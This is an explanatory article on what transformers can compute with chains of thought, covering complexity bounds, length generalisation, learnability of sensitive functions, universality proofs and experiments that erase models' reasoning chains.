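Let CoT(*t*) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing about *t* tokens, where *t* may depend on the input length *n*. TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and SPACE(*t*) is the set it can solve using about *t* cells of tape. Merrill and Sabharwal prove three relations, in which ⊆ means that the second set contains the first:

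- TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*)
- CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*n*² + *t*²), ignoring logarithmic factors
- CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

The first is the simulation described above. The second comes from counting the work a computer does to run the model. The computer processes *n* + *t* tokens and compares each one with at most *n* + *t* others. The third comes from running the model more slowly, storing only the written tokens and recomputing everything else each time.

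These relations, with the sharper limit that Li and colleagues found for short chains, give the following picture:

| Tokens written | What some transformer can solve | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| About log *n* | No known practical gain over answering at once | TC0 |
| About *n* | All regular languages, and anything a Turing machine solves in about *n* steps | About *n*² time and *n* cells of memory |
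| Any polynomial in *n* | Everything in P | P |
| Unlimited | Everything that an algorithm can solve | The same |

A chain of about log *n* tokens adds little because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. If the input has 1,000 symbols and the chain consists of ten binary tokens, there are only 1,024 chains. For each one, the circuit checks whether the model would write those tokens, and it uses the answer from the chain that passes. In general, the number of possible chains grows only as a power of *n*, so the circuit keeps a fixed depth and a polynomial size. A model with such a short chain still cannot solve the cup problem at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ.

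With about *n* intermediate tokens, the model can solve the cup problem and recognize every other regular language. With about *n*², it can also find out whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that chain could be a hundred million tokens long. Chains of polynomial length let the model solve exactly the problems in P, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

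The last row of the table describes Turing completeness. It requires a model that controls when it stops, by writing a special token, because nobody can say in advance how many steps an arbitrary algorithm will take.

### Slightly more steps, strictly more problems

The three relations do not show whether a small increase in the number of steps ever helps. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026), Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved that it does. For any reasonable step budget *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and any ε above zero, a model can solve strictly more problems with *r*(*n*)¹⁺ᵋ steps than with *r*(*n*). For example, some problems can be solved with about *n*¹·⁰¹ tokens but not with about *n*. The result does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

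A computer can simulate a chain of *n* tokens in *n*³ steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, a computer can solve strictly more problems in *n*⁹ steps than in *n*³. A transformer can simulate those *n*⁹ steps with *n*⁹ tokens, so it can solve strictly more problems with *n*⁹ tokens than with *n*.

Le and colleagues use a padding argument to narrow the gap. Suppose that *n*¹·⁰¹ tokens solved nothing that *n* tokens could not. Take any problem that a model can solve with *n*¹·⁰² tokens, and add filler symbols to the end of each input. The model still needs the same number of tokens, but the input is longer. With the right amount of filler, this number equals the padded length to the power 1.01, so by assumption a chain as long as the padded input would be enough. The model can write the filler itself at the start of its chain, so it can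 solve the original problem with *n*¹·⁰¹ tokens and, by assumption, with *n*.

The same argument then covers *n*¹·⁰⁴, *n*¹·⁰⁸ and so on. After ten rounds the exponent exceeds 9, which contradicts the weaker fact.

For a million-token input, *n*¹·⁰¹ is only about 15 per cent more than *n*. The theorem ignores constant factors and describes only what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it does not imply that 15 per cent more steps would help at that length. It also does not identify an everyday problem that needs the extra steps. Le and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic factor ever makes a difference, and whether a similar hierarchy exists for chains shorter than the input.

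### Tasks that need long chains

Theorists have proved that some familiar tasks require a chain of at least a certain length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers models with hard attention, where each head reads a single position. To determine whether a string of *n* bits contains an odd number of 1s, such a model must write a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to *n*.

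The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each token that the model writes can then depend on only a limited number of the other bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing the bits that the tokens depend on determines the model's answer while many bits remain free. But flipping any free bit changes whether the total is odd or even, so the model must be wrong on some inputs.

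Amiri and colleagues prove similar minimums for finding the median of *n* numbers, computing a middle digit of a product, and finding a route through a network. For multiplication, a chain of about *n* log *n* tokens is enough, far fewer than the *n*² steps of the method taught in school. Hard-attention models can solve some regular languages with no chain, but all the others need a chain at least proportional to the length of the input. The cup problem needs such a chain, so for these models no method can be much shorter than writing the order after every swap.

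The content of the chain matters too. If the model writes only dots before its answer to the odd-or-even question, no polynomial number of dots is enough under hard attention. In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues trained models on chains that left out some partial results. The models still succeeded when the chain kept every second or third result, but not when it kept far fewer. This fits the theory, which allows the chain to be shortened by a constant factor.

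Real language models average over many positions, so these minimums may not apply to them. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied the question with a different simplified model, the *bounded attention prefix oracle* (BAPO). It splits the text at an arbitrary point and lets the right part receive only a summary of the left part in a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of individual tokens that the right part selects. Each written token must be computable under these limits, wherever the text is split.

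Under this limit, three tasks need chains whose length is at least proportional to that of the input: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, checking whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of a given number, and finding a route through a network. By contrast, following a series of pointers, each giving the location of the next, takes a number of tokens that depends on how many pointers there are to follow, even if the input is much longer.

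Tomlinson and colleagues then tested two commercial models on the three hard tasks. The number of reasoning tokens that GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Performance fell sharply when the token budget was too small. These results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it, because a model may write more than it needs to or may not have learned a shorter method.

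The results also depend heavily on which simplified model is used. The odd-or-even question needs a long chain under hard attention but no chain in the BAPO model, where one bit can record whether the left part has an odd number of 1s. Deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s needs a long chain in the BAPO model, but an ordinary attention head with enough precision can do it in one pass by averaging all the bits. A proof that some task needs a long chain therefore applies to a commercial model only to the extent that the simplified model resembles it.

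### Adding steps without text

A model can also gain serial steps without writing anything. A *looped* transformer does this by applying the same layers repeatedly. Coconut, a related design, appends the model's final vector to the input where an ordinary model would append a token. Researchers call both *latent reasoning*.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares how many steps a chain of thought and a looped model need to evaluate a circuit. A chain of thought computes one gate at a time, so its length grows with the number of gates. A looped model can compute all the gates at the same depth together, so the number of loops grows only with the depth. For example, a looped model can repeatedly combine 1,000 swaps in pairs and finish in about ten rounds, while a model that writes the order after each swap needs 1,000 steps.

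In general, looped models with (log *n*)*ᵏ* loops solve exactly the problems in TC*ᵏ*, the class of problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits solve with depth about (log *n*)*ᵏ*. Chains with the same number of tokens solve only problems in TC*ᵏ*⁻¹, which theorists believe is a smaller class. But a loop takes more computation than a token, because the looped model recomputes the vectors at every position, and in Xu and Sato's construction those vectors grow with the size of the circuit. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a token can still take about the same time on modern hardware, because writing a token leaves much of the processor idle.

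A chain of thought has an advantage on some counting problems, such as estimating the number of ways to colour a network so that no neighbours match. Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so repeated chains can sample possible solutions and estimate their number. Xu and Sato prove that this sampling can give reliable estimates where an exact count is intractable for a looped model without randomness. The advantage comes from the random choices, so a latent model that could also make them might match it.

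### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write one long chain of steps, or it can write many short chains and a program can take the most common answer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of using a limited amount of computation. The model receives a network made of two separate pieces and must determine which of two points is in the same piece as the starting point.

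One chain of polynomial length solves this task on every network. But if the chains have a fixed length, a majority vote over any polynomial number of them does barely better than a coin toss, assuming that some problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory are outside TC0. The proof uses a fixed-depth circuit that runs all the short chains in parallel and counts their votes with a majority gate, so the vote adds no serial depth.

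Mirtaheri and colleagues also studied an idealised explorer that begins at the starting point and can look up the neighbours only of points it has already found. In one set of networks, the route has *d* consecutive stretches, each with a short path of length *l* and another path twice as long. The explorer cannot tell in advance which path is shorter, so it needs about 1.5*ld* queries on average, although the shortest route has length *ld*. A single run allowed somewhat more than 2*ld* queries almost always succeeds when *d* is large.

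A run with a smaller budget has to choose correctly by chance at many junctions. With 100 stretches and a budget 5 per cent above the length of the shortest route, the theorem implies that one run exceeds the accuracy of a coin toss by at most about 0.12 percentage points. A majority vote would need tens of thousands of runs to be right two times out of three, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with *d*.

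This second result is about the explorer, and Mirtaheri and colleagues offer only informal reasons why a language model should behave like one. Their experiments gave similar results, though. For both small transformers trained on the task and an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, making up for slightly shorter chains required many more of them over part of the range. The task is poorly suited to voting because each step depends on the one before, but many short attempts can work well on a problem where each attempt has a fair chance of success and a program can check the answer.

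### What a larger budget cannot fix

A Turing-complete system can run any algorithm, but a person can easily state many problems that no algorithm can solve. One is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever.

If some model always answered this question correctly, a programmer could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses the model to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. *D* then runs forever if the model answers yes and stops if the model answers no. When *D* receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the model answered. The model is therefore wrong about *D*, so no such model exists.

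A longer chain, a larger model, or access to a calculator or a search program does not help, because a computer can run all of these and *D* can therefore include them. But the proof only shows that every model fails on some programs. A model may still be right about nearly all the programs that people write. It can also simulate a program step by step, which gives the right answer if the program stops but goes on forever if it doesn't.

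For other problems, algorithms exist, but all the known ones take far too long. Suppose a question lists conditions on 100 yes-or-no variables, such as "either *x*₃ is true or *x*₁₇ is false", and asks whether any setting of the variables meets all of them. The obvious method is to try all 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even with only one token per setting, a system writing a billion tokens a second would need about 40 trillion years. A user can type this question into the same box as the question about 1,000 swaps, which takes only about 5,000 tokens at about five tokens per swap.

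Specialised programs improve on trying every setting by ruling out large groups of settings at once, and they solve many practical problems of this kind with thousands of variables. But nobody has found a method that is fast on every instance. This problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Tomlinson and colleagues note that a transformer cannot solve such a problem with chains of polynomial length unless P equals NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described that question as still unsolved on 28 November 2026.

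Some limits hold whatever the answer to that question. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. A computer can simulate a transformer's chain of polynomial length in polynomial time, so no transformer can solve this problem on every board with such a chain.

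Real models also have a fixed context window, which the chain and the question share. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A window that size has room for about 51,000 orders of the cups at five tokens each, minus the space taken by the list of swaps. Strictly speaking, a model with a fixed window isn't Turing complete, and neither is a laptop, because its memory is also fixed. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore restates earlier universality proofs as results about machines with a maximum running time and tape length.

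The two maximums matter separately if a model can summarise its chain and discard the rest, because the window then has to hold only what the computation still needs. For the cups, that is the current order, the place in the list and the remaining swaps. If an algorithm needs a large working memory, its state can't be summarised so briefly and may not fit in the window, however often the model summarises.

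## Why an architecture that can compute anything may still not learn to

The universality proofs described so far show that suitable weights exist. Lewandowski and colleagues proved universality for particular models, namely Meta's open model Llama 4 and small, untrained networks with random weights.

### Running a universal machine on a language model

Their proof uses a *Lag system*, a type of machine that Hao Wang described in 1963. It has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step, the machine reads the first two symbols, appends the output of the rule for that pair to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is ABC and the rule for AB gives X, the string becomes BCX.

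A Lag system can read only the front of its string, but a rule that appends a copy of the first symbol moves that symbol to the back. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used such rules to rotate the string so that every symbol eventually returns to the front, which lets the string hold the tape of a Turing machine. Their system had 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and they found a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro follow all of them.

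Lewandowski and colleagues use a smaller version with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, which simulates the universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. All but 14 of the rules append one symbol, which leaves the string's length unchanged. The other 14 append two, which lets the string grow. Without them, the machine's memory would be limited to the length of its input, and it would not be universal.

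The machine only applies its rules, so 1,857 tests are enough for a proof. A model that gives the right output for every rule, and always gives the same output for the same input, can simulate the machine for any number of steps. To make the output repeatable, the researchers fixed the random seeds and always took the most probable token.

A program outside the model runs the loop. At each step, it gives the model a fixed prompt followed by the two symbols at the front of the string, appends the model's answer to the end of the string, and moves forward by one symbol. The model receives only this short input each time, so the string can be much longer than the context window. For full universality, the program needs unlimited storage for the string.

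Normally, each new token goes directly after the text that the language model has just read, but here it goes at the end of a string that the model has mostly not read. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure might seem peculiar, because training teaches a model to predict the next token.

For Llama 4, the fixed prompt contains the whole rule table, with each symbol written as a pair of tokens. An automated search kept revising the prompt, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until the model applied all 1,857 correctly.

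The researchers kept the untrained networks' random weights and gave them no prompt. They trained only an encoder, which turns each symbol into a vector for the network, and a decoder, which turns the network's output back into a symbol. They tried three designs, one based on attention and two on other mechanisms, with 30 random initialisations. When the vectors had 64 numbers, every run got all the rules right within the limit of 20,000 rounds of fitting, and some runs needed only about 1,000.

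### How much of the work the model does

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds programmability but no computational power, so published failures of language models at planning, logic and mathematics do not reflect inherent computational limits. They argue that better prompts would, in principle, remove these failures. They accept that some problems are undecidable and that the computation required limits what users can get in practice.

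But anything that can look up 1,857 entries would pass the same test, including a clerk with a printed table. *On the boundaries of solvability and unsolvability in tag systems* (2009), a survey of close relatives of Lag systems, describes a universal Turing machine with a much smaller table. It has 6 states and 4 symbols, so it needs at most 24 rules. Universality comes from combining a rule table with a loop and unlimited memory, and the model replaces only the table. With Llama 4, the prompt supplies the table as well, so the model only has to find a pair of symbols in a list and copy the entry beside it.

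Much of the untrained networks' success comes from the fitted encoder and decoder. Each rule's output is one of 249 symbols, which takes about 8 bits to specify, so all the outputs together take about 15,000 bits. The fitted code assigns 64 numbers to each of 249 symbols, almost 16,000 numbers in total, so it has ample room for the table. But the encoder and decoder handle one symbol at a time, while every rule depends on two, so the frozen network has to combine them. The experiment shows that random networks mix pairs of inputs well enough for a suitable code to extract the right answers. Producing this particular behaviour still took training, even though the fitting changed no weights inside the network.

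A universal machine also needs someone to supply the algorithm. To solve the cup problem on this system, a person would have to write the swapping procedure as a program for the 15-state machine and encode it in the string. If nobody knows a good method for a problem but a program can check proposed answers, the machine can try every candidate in turn. Finding a 1,000-character proof this way, with an alphabet of 50 characters, could require checking up to about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ candidates.

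Lewandowski and colleagues are therefore right that failing a task with a known algorithm does not show that the architecture, given a loop and enough memory, cannot do it. The same is true of the clerk with the printed table. Their argument does not establish whether a trained model will carry out the right procedure when someone asks in ordinary words, which depends on the weights that training finds.

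### Generalising to longer problems

Training usually works by *gradient descent*. It starts from random weights, measures the error on some examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The examples have a limited length. A model trained on lists of up to 30 swaps may learn a procedure that works for any number of swaps, which would give length generalisation, or it may learn something that works only up to 30.

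More data and larger models don't guarantee that a model will learn to solve problems longer than those it was trained on. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion weights to add 15-digit numbers. None could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did produce models that could add 60-digit numbers, but beyond a certain amount, extra training data made little difference.

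Theorists study length generalisation with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many symbols so far meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can check brackets nested at most four deep by checking that opening brackets exceed closing ones by zero to four at every point and that the totals match at the end. The theory assumes an idealised learner that takes all examples up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the learner finds a solution that also works on longer inputs once the examples are long enough.

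Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate how long training examples must be to distinguish any two C-RASP programs, even if the programs have only two layers of counting. Their proof turns an equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if the counts of certain letters satisfy the equation. A second program rejects every string. If the equation has a solution, the programs differ, but only on strings long enough to contain one, so shorter training examples cannot distinguish them. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length for any pair of programs, a computer could check all the strings up to that length and determine whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

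The result for fixed-precision transformers, which are closer to real ones, is less extreme. Yang and colleagues proved that examples whose length is exponential in the size of the program are always enough, and that some programs need examples that long. These are worst cases, and simple tasks such as deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s need much shorter examples. But the learner in these theorems sees every example up to the required length and fits them all perfectly, so the difficult cases should be even harder to learn through ordinary training.

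### Chains of thought that work at greater lengths

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* applies the same theory to chains of thought. The paper proves that if a C-RASP program with simple information about positions can produce every token of a chain, using a fixed set of symbols, such chains can solve only problems in TC0, the same limit as for a model that answers in one pass. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealised learner cannot extend a chain for the cup problem to every length, although suitable weights exist.

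To simulate a Turing machine, the model has to return to a particular cell among many that hold the same symbol and find the latest value written there, and both operations are hard to learn. Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built construction does this with attention scores whose differences shrink as the chain grows, so a learner limited to fixed precision cannot rely on them.

The paper's remedy changes how the problem and the chain are written. Each cell gets its own label, a *signpost token*, which the chain repeats whenever it refers to that cell. The chain also records changes instead of values, for example "cell 7: 0 to 1", so the model can find the current value by counting instead of searching for the latest entry. If cell 7 started at 0 and has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it now holds 1. The idealised learner can then learn to simulate any Turing machine,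 using a chain proportional in length to the input length plus the machine's running time.

This does not contradict the negative result, because the number of different labels has to grow with the size of the problem. A real model has a fixed context window of *N* tokens, for which *N*/2 labels are enough. During training, the labels on short examples start from a random number, so training covers high labels as well as low ones.

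For a problem outside TC0, the negative result guarantees only that some way of increasing the test length with the training length will make the idealised learner fail repeatedly. The test problems may have to be far longer than the training ones, so the theorem does not rule out a model that works at twice the training length.

The researchers trained transformers with 25 million weights on sequences of up to 30 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 60. For the odd-or-even problem, the new format alternates "even" and "odd" until the chain has one more token than the input has 1s, and the last token is the answer. For 1101, the chain is "even, odd, even, odd". Models using this format succeeded at twice the training length, while models using an ordinary chain failed. When tracking five objects, models with signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording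 changes improved the results further. These figures come from the three best training runs for each format, so a typical run may do worse.

Signposts also helped three older open language models that had no special training. With ordinary numbers as labels in the prompts, their accuracy on the five-object task generally rose, especially on longer sequences. For most real problems, though, it is unclear what the "cells" would be or how a chain should record changes to them.

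C-RASP is an imperfect guide to what transformers learn. In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, its basic version correctly predicted 13 of 16 results on length generalisation, the best score among seven theories. But it wrongly implied that transformers could not learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it. Small transformers trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols did this on inputs of up to 256 in 5 of 27 configurations. C-RASP can only average evenly over earlier positions, whereas a transformer's attention can pick out a position by its content.

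### A chain that gradient descent can learn

The idealised learner selects a transformer without training it. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved a positive result about gradient descent itself. They study problems such as this small one: "b = +a, c = −b, a = −1". The model writes the value of each variable in turn: a = −1, b = −1, c = +1. Each step applies an action to the previous value, and the actions can be turns of a dial or rearrangements of objects.

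Their transformer has one layer. For the dial, training has two stages:

1. On problems with one step, gradient descent adjusts the calculation that follows attention, which learns to apply an action to a value.
2. On problems with two steps, it adjusts attention, which learns to find the action for the next step by matching variable names.

The trained model then solves problems with up to about *dᶜ* steps, where *d* is the number of different tokens and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. If *d* were 10,000 and *c* were ½, that would be about 100 steps.

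For any two settings of a dial, exactly one turn leads from the first to the second. But of the 120 rearrangements of five cups, 24 move a cup from the first position to the second. An action from the wrong part of the problem can therefore give the right answer, and attention stays more spread out. For rearrangements, Huang and colleagues prove generalisation only up to a constant multiple of the training length.

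The model can extend this range by training on its own answers. In each round, it solves problems twice as long as before and then trains on the chains it wrote. After a number of rounds proportional to log *d*, it reaches the longest problems the vocabulary allows. Following one of five or more objects through a series of rearrangements is as hard as the cup problem, which is believed to be outside TC0. This result was the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve such a problem.

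The theorem is compatible with the barrier for a fixed set of symbols, because every step in these problems has its own variable name. The names work like signposts, and longer problems need more of them. The proof also simplifies the model considerably by letting only 2 of the 25 blocks in the attention matrix change during training, and its guarantees hold as *d* grows without limit.

More importantly, the training examples contain the correct intermediate steps. Whoever wrote them already had an algorithm, and the model learned to carry it out and extend it. Even the self-training starts from a model that learned short chains this way. The theorem does not cover a model that must discover the steps from only questions and final answers.

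### Functions that depend on every bit

Training can also miss solutions to problems that need no chain at all. With suitable weights, a transformer can determine in one pass whether a string has an odd number of 1s, yet transformers have persistent trouble learning to do so. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this by the function's *average sensitivity*. For a random input of *n* bits, this is the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped:

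- For the odd-or-even question, it is *n*, because flipping any bit changes the answer.
- For whether 1s outnumber 0s, it grows with √*n* and is about 8 for 100 bits, because a single bit matters only when the counts are nearly equal.
- For reporting the first bit, it is 1.

Attention takes weighted averages, so when it spreads over 1,000 bits, flipping one of them changes the result only slightly. To give a different answer, the model has to magnify that change. It can do this with layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its numbers and so enlarges small differences when the spread is close to zero. But then a slight change to the weights can alter the spread, and therefore the answer.

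Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable. If a sufficiently wide transformer answers the odd-or-even question correctly, a tiny random change to its weights will substantially change its output on long enough inputs. The expected squared change is at least close to 1, where the two answers are +1 and −1. A model that always output 0 would also have a squared error of 1. Correct solutions are therefore isolated, surrounded by weights that fail on long inputs. This makes them hard to reach by gradient descent, which moves in small steps guided by the nearby error.

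They tested this by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. As the inputs got longer, solutions to the odd-or-even question became more fragile, while those for the two less sensitive functions barely changed. On 25-bit inputs, fragility rose sharply just as the error fell to zero, so some runs did find these solutions. The theorem concerns very long inputs and the shape of the error around a solution, so it does not prove that gradient descent must fail at any particular length.

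A chain of thought removes the problem. If the model writes down whether the count so far is odd or even, each new token depends only on the previous one and the next bit. Solutions with such a chain stayed robust even at about 300 bits. The written steps help here because they make the solution easier to learn. Earlier theoretical work explained the benefit of such steps by the serial computation they add, but the odd-or-even question is in TC0 and doesn't need the extra computation.

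Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, measured how much of the space of weights computes functions of this kind. They count the inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. There are no such inputs when the question is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and exponentially many when it is whether 1s outnumber 0s. They proved that when the inputs are long enough, random weights almost certainly compute a function with many such inputs. The weights that compute odd-or-even at every length have zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area.

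Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable", but this overstates the difficulty in practice. Reporting the first bit is in the same category, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, yet transformers learn it easily at ordinary lengths. Random starting weights almost never compute such a function, but training changes the weights, and a model can work for thousands of bits without being right at every length. Kövér and colleagues also prove that if layer normalisation includes a fixed constant to prevent division by zero, as it does in real models, no transformer of their type can distinguish inputs at every length with a fixed margin of confidence. This means no real model of this type succeeds at every length on any task.

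### Solutions that training misses

Training may never find a suitable setting of the weights, even if one exists. In their comparison, Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers on 19 tasks, with inputs of up to 256 symbols or more complex structures of similar size. Of the 17 tasks in TC0, training produced a good solution at the largest size for only 8. Some of the others may be impossible for any fixed transformer, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what one can compute. But training also failed on tasks that transformers can express, such as repeating the lookup described above two or three times in a row.

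On the odd-or-even question, the models failed even with eight bits. After training on 65,536 examples, they got between 50 and 59 per cent of the training examples right, although there are only 256 different eight-bit strings. Limited expressivity cannot explain this failure, since a small table would hold all the answers. Hahn and Rofin successfully trained models on longer strings, and the best runs of Liu and colleagues exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on sequences of 100 steps. The training method and the details of the model therefore matter a great deal.

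Changes to the training examples can also affect what a model learns. Altabaa and colleagues found that their models learned to check whether a network contains a particular connection when training gave feedback on every connection, but not when it gave feedback only on the final answer. Performance on addition improved with more data and varied widely between runs. A failure to learn under one training method is therefore weak evidence that another will fail. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most versions of the tasks they gave it at sizes up to 128, though addition was one of the exceptions.

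## Experiments that remove the intermediate steps

Researchers can test how much a trained model relies on its chain of thought by deleting or altering the chain just before the model answers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to problems for which theory limits how accurate any model can be without its chain.

The *ceiling* of a task is the best accuracy that a circuit of some fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on random inputs. Because the ceiling is an average over inputs rather than a worst-case limit, researchers can compare it directly with a test score.

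### A task where a model can only guess

The main task is a version of the cup problem. Each item in the list is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, a group called A₅. Their combined effect is also one of these 60, so a random guess is right 1.67 per cent of the time.

If the list could contain single swaps, a shallow circuit could count them, find out whether the total was odd or even, and rule out half of the 120 possible orders. Restricting the task to A₅ removes this clue, because every rearrangement in A₅ amounts to an even number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), no fixed-depth circuit does noticeably better than guessing on this task once the list is long enough. The proof builds on 2013 work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. It disguises lists with random rearrangements, as in the earlier argument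 about models that get two thirds of lists right.

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. The models learned to write the combined result after each item, and they then answered correctly at every length. The researchers then let each model finish this chain of results, replaced it with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, and made the model answer. Accuracy fell to chance, between 1.48 and 1.88 per cent.

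The theorem behind this prediction has a short proof. The replacement text does not depend on the chain, so a shallow circuit can produce it from the question alone. The model then needs only one more forward pass to answer, and two shallow computations in a row are still shallow, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The proof holds for any weights, and the experiments gave the same result after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On lists of 32, models trained this way scored 71 to 80 per cent with their chains and 1.4 to 1.9 per cent without them.

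He and colleagues also trained models that never wrote a chain. During training, these models received the correct combined result at every position in the list, so they did not lack feedback. On A₅ they succeeded on short lists and failed on long ones, and the point of failure depended on the number of layers:

| Layers | Items a model could follow in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
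| 8 | About 110 |

Lengthening the whole list barely changed the first two figures. Experiment and theorem agree most closely here, since a model with a fixed number of layers should stop working at some length, and these models did. The figures also show that a layer can handle more than one item. A four-layer model that followed 30 rearrangements must have combined several of them in parallel, as the shortcut solutions of Liu and colleagues do.

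### Erasing a chain and training without one

A model that learned to use a chain may do much worse without it than a model that never had one. Another task in *Ceiling of a Task* amounts to turning a dial with 60 positions. Only the total amount of turning matters, so a fixed-depth circuit can solve the task at any length by adding up the turns, and the ceiling is 100 per cent. Models trained without a chain solved this task even with 128 turns, but models trained with one fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

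The limit on one-pass computation cannot explain that fall. During training, the second group always had the previous result in the text, so they only needed to learn to apply one more turn to it and did not have to learn to add up the whole list. The same applies to short lists in A₅, where four-layer models trained without a chain could follow about 30 items, but models of the same size with erased chains were at chance even on lists of 8.

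The theorem sets only an upper limit on what a transformer can compute without its chain, and a model with an erased chain can fall far below it. He and colleagues conclude that such a model can still compute exactly what one pass allows, but their own results on the dial contradict this. An erasure experiment therefore measures how much a particular model depends on its chain. To find out whether a task needs a chain, researchers have to train models without one, and even then a failure may reflect the training rather than the task.

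A third task, which combines a five-position dial with the 12 even rearrangements of four objects, shows such a failure. A fixed-depth circuit can solve it completely, but at length 128 the models trained without a chain were right only a quarter of the time. Counting alone narrows the answer to four possibilities, and guessing among them gives the same score, so the models had learned only the counting part of the solution.

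The researchers also tried shorter chains on A₅, in which the model wrote only every second result or, in other versions, results spaced further apart. Accuracy stayed at chance with every shortened chain. The theory does not require this failure. It implies that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens, but a chain that skips every other result still grows with the list. Each pass would have to combine only a few rearrangements, and models with the same number of layers could combine about 30 when trained to do so. In experiments on strings of bits, Amiri and colleagues found that models could skip one or two results at a time.

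### Erasing the chains of open reasoning models

He and colleagues next gave the A₅ task, described in words, to the Qwen3 models, which are open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed the effect of each rotation on each orientation, and asked for the final orientation after 4 to 16 rotations. The largest model with its full chain was right 62 per cent of the time on four rotations. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain, no model exceeded 3 per cent at any length.

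The depth of a forward pass is unlikely to explain these failures. Two-layer networks can learn to follow eight rearrangements, and the large models also failed on the dial task, which one pass can solve at any length. The large models had not learned to do these tasks in a single pass from a description in a prompt. Even with their full chains, no model scored above 7.5 per cent on the lists longer than eight rotations.

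For mathematics, the researchers used Qwen3-32B and three models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights trained on chains from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' scores on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME.

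Without a chain of thought, the models still solved 13 to 33 per cent of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. Removing the chain lowered accuracy by about the same amount at every model size, because larger models did better both with and without it.

He and colleagues also made Qwen3-32B answer the 2024 AIME questions after only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain. It was right 13, 33 and 60 per cent of the time, and the part it had kept already contained the answer in 16, 38 and 68 per cent of cases. The similar rates suggest that the model mostly copied an answer it had already written and could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass.

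Shuffling the sentences in a finished reasoning chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The model had already written the chain in its original order, with each step building on earlier ones. One of the shuffled sentences stated the answer, and the model only had to find it, so the result does not show that the order of reasoning is unimportant.

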